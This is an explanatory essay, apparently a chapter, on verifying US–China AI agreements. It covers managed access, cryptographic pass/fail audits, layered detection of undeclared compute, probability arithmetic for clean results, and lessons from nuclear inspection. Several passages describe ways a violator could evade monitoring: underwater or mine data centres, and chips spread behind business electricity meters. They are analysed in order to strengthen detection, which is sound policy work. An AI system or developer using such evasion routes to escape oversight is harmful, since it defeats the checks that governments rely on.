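Managed access is an older answer to the same problem. The chemical weapons treaty lets the inspected state remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and admit only individual inspectors to some rooms. The state can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is harmless.

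The United States and the Soviet Union used physical measurements in this way. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that inspectors could tell the two apart by measurement because their warheads were arranged differently. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying only containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

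Some of this also applies to a data centre. Inspectors could count chips in randomly chosen racks, with the screens covered, or follow a cable without reading what passes through it. But logging off the computers would keep inspectors from seeing the evidence on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

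### Checks that reveal only the result

Cryptographers have developed some of those tools. Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and the right data, while revealing only the result. An auditor could use this to check whether Larch's training data contain prohibited material, and see only a pass or a fail.

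A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 1.6 trillion bits, so a thief could not steal it through a few hundred results. Many results together might still reveal a company's schedule, and Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes of output could leak an important algorithm. A bare "fail" also gives an honest company no chance to explain itself. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the minimum output and letting the tests output more only if an investigation requires it.

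The test has to run on a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the two sides guard jointly after both have examined the hardware. A developer would send in encrypted data and code, and the cluster would repeat part of the declared work and release only the result. Neither side would have to send its model to a machine that the other controlled.

The parties can also limit what inspectors keep. The chemical weapons treaty forbids inspectors to keep material that proves irrelevant. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that data owners hold their own records, encrypted and in their own country, and delete them after perhaps a few days if no discrepancy appears. They estimate that storing users' prompts would add at most about 0.01% to the cost of answering them, so the objection to longer storage is privacy rather than expense.

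Such a short retention period would have ruined the investigation of Larch, because the auditor saw March's electricity figures only after the month had ended. Developers could compromise by deleting most prompts quickly but keeping the job logs and power records for a year. The auditor could hold hashes of those records to detect any later alteration.

### What exists and what is only a proposal

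| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a chip's memory while it works | On sale in recent Nvidia chips; suitable for less sensitive work at limited scale |
| Re-running declared work to check it | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200s, with network taps |
| Adversarial trials | The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks |
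| Jointly guarded clusters | Proposed; Baker and colleagues list them among the things still to build |
| A complete system for a treaty | Proposed |

The trials at Lucid may be the most useful item on the list. According to Amodo, the attacking team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. A government deciding whether to rely on a tool needs to know how people have beaten it, and a company selling the tool has little reason to find out.

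Chinese researchers are interested in the same methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. The Oxford group is more cautious and expects that highly sensitive work, including most of what the United States and China would want to check, will first need serious investment in data-centre security.

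### What American and Chinese authors agree on

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) through the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. The paper concludes that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks, but governments would first have to turn their goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. It adds that the methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements both countries could accept will need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

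That modest conclusion commits neither government to anything, but joint research can help prepare for a treaty. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of its ideas. AI is moving too fast for a process that long, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing that start unofficially.

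### Who might run the inspections

If the United States and China inspected each other directly, each would have inspectors it trusts but also the best opportunity to spy. Daley suggests a technical secretariat that both countries govern. It would receive narrowly defined records, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if they did not match. As a further safeguard, the OPCW's rules bar citizens of the accusing and accused states from joining a challenge inspection team.

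The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes giving a leading role to countries without frontier AI companies, because they have no company to favour and less use for stolen methods. It recommends Australia, which hosts 21 stations that monitor for nuclear tests. But it concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so Australia would be more plausible as one member of a larger body than as the sole inspector.

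Companies might try mutual checks sooner. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models, though only the public models.

Panda expects politics to remain a bigger obstacle than technology, as it was for nuclear weapons. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to continue talks on AI safety, and discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would not give either country a right to inspect anything, but the officials who ran it could also ask each other about unexplained findings, much like the permanent consultative commissions that Baker and colleagues recommend based on the history of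 arms control.

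## How much confidence a clean result deserves

Most inspections of AI developers will turn up nothing, either because there is nothing to find or because the inspectors missed something. A clean result is more reassuring if the search was likely to find a hidden project had one existed. Nobody has measured that likelihood for AI, but calculations with made-up percentages show which assumptions matter most.

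### A violator picks the weakest check

Suppose that auditors catch a false entry in a declaration 95% of the time but find an undeclared cluster only 30% of the time. A violator who knows this will build an undeclared cluster, so the chance of catching that violator is about 30%. The average of the two rates, 62.5%, would apply only if violators chose between the two methods at random. Doubling the detection rate for undeclared clusters to 60% would therefore double the chance of catching this violator, but catching 99% of false entries would not change it.

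This rule assumes the violator can afford the safer route. A hidden data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a small company may have to risk the false entry. The rule also doesn't apply to honest mistakes, since nobody chooses those to avoid detection.

Making one kind of hidden data center harder to conceal can lead a violator to choose another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a submerged site could do training runs with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large runs currently need so much hands-on maintenance. Underwater microphones could help find such a site, but a violator might then prefer a mine, where repairs are much easier and construction can pass for ordinary mining.

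Even a 30% chance of detection may be enough to deter. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a rational violator with a chance $p$ of getting caught cheats only if

$$p\times\text{penalty}<(1-p)\times\text{gain}$$

If the chance of detection is 30%, the penalty has to be at least 2.3 times the gain to deter a violation. California's maximum fine of $1 million would therefore deter only a developer that stood to gain less than about $430,000, unless it also feared for its reputation. Larger penalties can make up for a weak search, but probably not if the violator expects a decisive lead over its rivals.

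### Several methods together

If three methods each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden project, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.5^3=87.5\%$$

But some violators are better at hiding than others. Suppose that half are careless, and each method finds 80% of their projects, while the other half are careful, and each method finds 20% of theirs. Each method still averages 50%. Together, the three methods find 99% of the careless violators' projects and 49% of the careful ones', or 74% overall. If all three methods always missed the same projects, together they would find only 50%.

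Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, which they consider largely independent. Three are technical (network taps, sensors and security features in chips) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. That is a goal for now, because they expect violators to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how effective the other three are.

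The three layers that rely on people also share a weakness, because they are all less effective when the staff is small and loyal. An auditor has to count the methods separately for each way of cheating, since a power sensor in a declared data centre won't help find an undeclared one.

The IAEA gets overlapping evidence by comparing three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools the agency uses for this. Krawec asked how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start.

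Krawec rates a public database of open-source information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check and label them. An independent group could build one for AI without anyone's consent. Krawec rates wider voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible. A compulsory list of all the hardware in each data centre is rated low, because no organisation has the power to demand such a list.

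The method applies well here, but the streams of evidence have to be truly independent. If a company announces that it has three data centres and ten newspapers repeat the claim, the eleven documents in a database would amount to only one piece of evidence. The low rating for hardware lists is also discouraging, since chip counts are among the better ways to find work a company did not report.

### What to believe afterwards

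Let $h$ be the chance, before the search, that a developer or state has a hidden project, and $d$ the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the chance that a hidden project exists after a clean result is

$$\frac{h(1-d)}{h(1-d)+(1-h)}$$

With $h$ at 10% and $d$ at 70%, this is 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. With $d$ at 30%, it is about 7%, so a weak search changes little.

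| Chance before the search | After a clean result, if the search finds 30% of projects | If it finds 70% | If it finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 23% | 5% |

Two governments can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean result. Suppose the search had a 70% chance of detecting cheating. A government that initially saw a 1% chance that its rival was cheating now sees almost no risk, while one that started at 50% still puts the chance at 23%.

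Repeating the search may not help the suspicious government much. The first search, which had a 70% chance of finding a hidden project if there was one, lowered the government's estimate that one exists from 10% to 3%. If a second search has the same chance, independent of the first, and also finds nothing, the estimate falls to 1%. But if the first search missed a project because it could not detect underground sites, the second will miss it for the same reason, so the estimate should stay at 3%.

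The hardest number to obtain is $d$. The IAEA can choose it for declared nuclear material by measuring enough items, but no such calculation exists for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could fully rule out a hidden one. It is hard to estimate from public information how small a cluster intelligence agencies could find.

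Trials could help show how much confidence a clean result deserves. One team could set up a test cluster in secret and see whether another finds it. Daley wants testers to use evasion methods agreed in advance, disclose who paid for the tests, report confidence intervals and let independent teams repeat the work.

Tracking 98.5% of chips, the AI Futures Project's figure in *Introducing Plan A*, would not make a clean result 98.5% certain, because the share of chips that inspectors can track is different from their chance of catching a violation. In the discussion of *additional research for plan a*, one participant's median estimate for a secret project is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects it. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, such a project could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

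### False alarms

Real searches also flag some honest developers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have a hidden project, and a search flags 70% of those 100 and 20% of the rest. It flags 70 guilty developers and 180 innocent ones, so an alarm is right only 28% of the time, which makes it hard to act on. False alarms barely weaken a clean result, however. Of the 750 developers with a clean result, 30 are guilty, or 4%, compared with about 3% if the search had no false alarms.

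Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing suspects with a method that takes few resources and checking them with one that takes more. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares this to pooled testing, where a laboratory tests many people together and then retests a few individually.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and there must be more by now. Suppose one of the 500 does undeclared work, and a study of power records has a 70% chance of flagging it but also flags 5% of the others. Inspectors then have about 25 innocent sites to visit. If a visit exposes a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly finds one at 1% of innocent sites, the expected number of false accusations falls from 25 to 0.25, but the overall detection rate also falls,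 from 70% to 63%.

### Finding the project in time

Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A yearly detection rate can therefore be misleading if the project takes less than a year. If searchers have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden cluster, they have a 72% chance over twelve months. But if the developer needs only four months to train its model, the searchers have a 34% chance of finding the cluster before training ends.

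A slow covert project gives searchers more time, but there is a limit to how slow it can usefully be. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

$$T=\frac{1}{g_H+g_S+g_I}$$

Here $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. A longer run would achieve less than one that started later with better chips and methods. For a world under a strict international halt, the paper assumes rates of 6%, 50% and 3%, which give a maximum run length of about 1.7 years. Searchers would have to find the project within roughly that time, and faster progress would leave them less time.

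The same paper considers an evader that hides groups of 16 chips behind the electricity meters of larger businesses. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such businesses as hosts. Spreading the chips out this way makes random inspections far more effective. If there were 10,000 possible hosts, inspectors would need to visit about 230 to have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 130, though they would still have to recognise the 16 chips there. They would need to visit 9,500 to have the same chance of reaching a single hidden site.

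### What the nuclear record supports

Real detection rates for AI are missing, but evidence from more than 50 years of nuclear inspection could stand in for them. Baker, who later led the RAND study of the six layers, reviewed the record of inspection under agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) weapons, and bans on nuclear tests.

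In each group, the strongest widely used system had no known major failure. These systems were IAEA inspections under the Additional Protocol, inspections under the INF, START I and New START treaties, and a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear tests. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against each, all detected. The sensor network picked up all six of North Korea's known tests. The weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably IAEA inspections without the Protocol.

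"A few" is a very small sample, though. A system that detects only 37% of violations would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. Baker himself calls the Protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, and the count leaves out any programme that nobody has found.

Baker gives two reasons to think few such secrets exist. States often want a bomb for deterrence or prestige, so they tell others when they have one. Of the ten that have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The prestige argument is weaker for AI, because a government or company with a secret model might gain most by using it quietly.

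Baker bases the comparison less on detection rates than on how hard inspection would be to arrange. Like nuclear inspectors, AI chip inspectors would be tracking a scarce physical item that few firms can make and that has civilian and military uses. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so revealing a data centre's location seems less extraordinary. Baker roughly calculates that AI inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones if the rules covered only the largest computing jobs.

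How much confidence a clean result deserves depends on preparation. Someone has to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments have to start with a modest system they can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, but the IAEA's early agreements were hard to strengthen because every state had to accept the Additional Protocol separately.

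Politics also affects how far the arms control record applies to AI. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for inspection strength, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. START I scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF treaty 53.7, while the ban on biological weapons scored 18.8. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged only 14 points more than the others. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but the paper makes a plausible case that political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does.

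The three highest-scoring treaties are the American–Russian treaties with a clean record in Baker's review. Both sides wanted strict checks and could insist on them. Wan and colleagues expect AI rules to rely more on reporting than on deep access to systems and training data. An AI agreement with so little access could not be expected to have a record like START's.

### Where the comparison breaks down

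Eight kilograms of plutonium make roughly one bomb, but a developer can copy a finished model as often as it likes. Missing one training run could therefore do more harm than missing one bomb's worth of plutonium. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes an essay by Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful model. An inspector who finds the training cluster after the model is public is too late to prevent its spread.

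The amount of compute worth detecting also shrinks as training methods improve. If training becomes 50% more efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need about 3 × 10²⁴ in three years. A search that reliably finds clusters above a fixed size therefore gets weaker every year, because smaller clusters can train the same model.

There is also no agreed dangerous amount of training compute to search for. The EU and California thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and Daley notes that some models gain new abilities by reasoning for longer, without another training run. Nuclear thresholds are also disputed. Baker cites critics who think a bomb needs only an eighth to a half of the IAEA's figures. But the physics behind those figures does not change, and no efficiency gain will make a gram of plutonium enough for a bomb.

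Nuclear inspectors also get more chances to detect undeclared work. Particles of enriched uranium can reveal a plant years after it closes, whereas a developer can delete a model and its logs in minutes. The chips and invoices remain, but they show only that someone could have trained a model.

Daley adds a strategic difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it, so a small lead was worth little. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country in front would have less reason to accept inspections and more reason to cheat.

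LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The arithmetic gives some support to starting at home, because a government can demand records from its own companies and so search much better there than abroad. Domestic searches would not help against a rival government's project.

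### Planning for the worst case

Panda and James McKeon complain that people who work on AI confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear programmes with arms control treaties, under which states check each other against negotiated limits. The two can tolerate very different amounts of error. One undeclared bomb would be a disaster for the IAEA's system, but one extra warhead hardly matters between countries with thousands. An AI agreement that bans a type of model is closer to the IAEA's problem, while one that limits each side's share of compute can tolerate some cheating.

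Panda and McKeon also warn against worst-case thinking. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon see similar fears about AI, of a rogue superintelligence or of a rival that crosses a threshold first. If inspectors had to rule out every imaginable hiding place, no search could succeed. Daley expects opponents of an agreement to exploit this by treating "every hypothetical evasion as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable".

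The weakest-link rule can easily lead to the same mistake. It helps inspectors decide where to spend the next dollar, because a clever violator will look for gaps in inspection, but it isn't evidence that such a violator exists. The calculation should include a submerged cluster of 100,000 chips, with a probability that reflects how hard it would be to build and maintain.

The severity of the worst case still matters, though. A remaining 3% chance of a hidden project may be acceptable if the project would give a rival a slightly better chatbot, but intolerable if it could lead to a loss of control over AI.

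### When people explain the evidence away

A search can find evidence of undeclared development and still end in a clean report if the people who read the evidence dismiss it. In the failure scenarios that accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and officials underestimate risks because they want their own side to succeed.

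If a search produces evidence of a hidden project 70% of the time, and officials follow up on that evidence only half the time, they find the project 35% of the time. If the chance of a hidden project was 10% before the search, a clean report lowers it to just under 7%, about the same as after the search with a 30% chance of detection.

Even an honest auditor can wrongly clear a developer. In the invented case of Larch, an auditor with a deadline could have accepted the stress test as the whole explanation and never found the three further weeks of what looked like training. Heavy penalties might deter Larch from cheating, but they could also make the auditor more reluctant to report a violation, since a mistaken accusation would do more damage. A hostile official may make the opposite mistake and treat every broken meter as a violation.

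Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what happens next. They could do the same for small discrepancies. If the rules require a visit for any unexplained power use above 3 MW, Larch's 3.9 MW leads to one, however reasonable Larch's explanation sounds.
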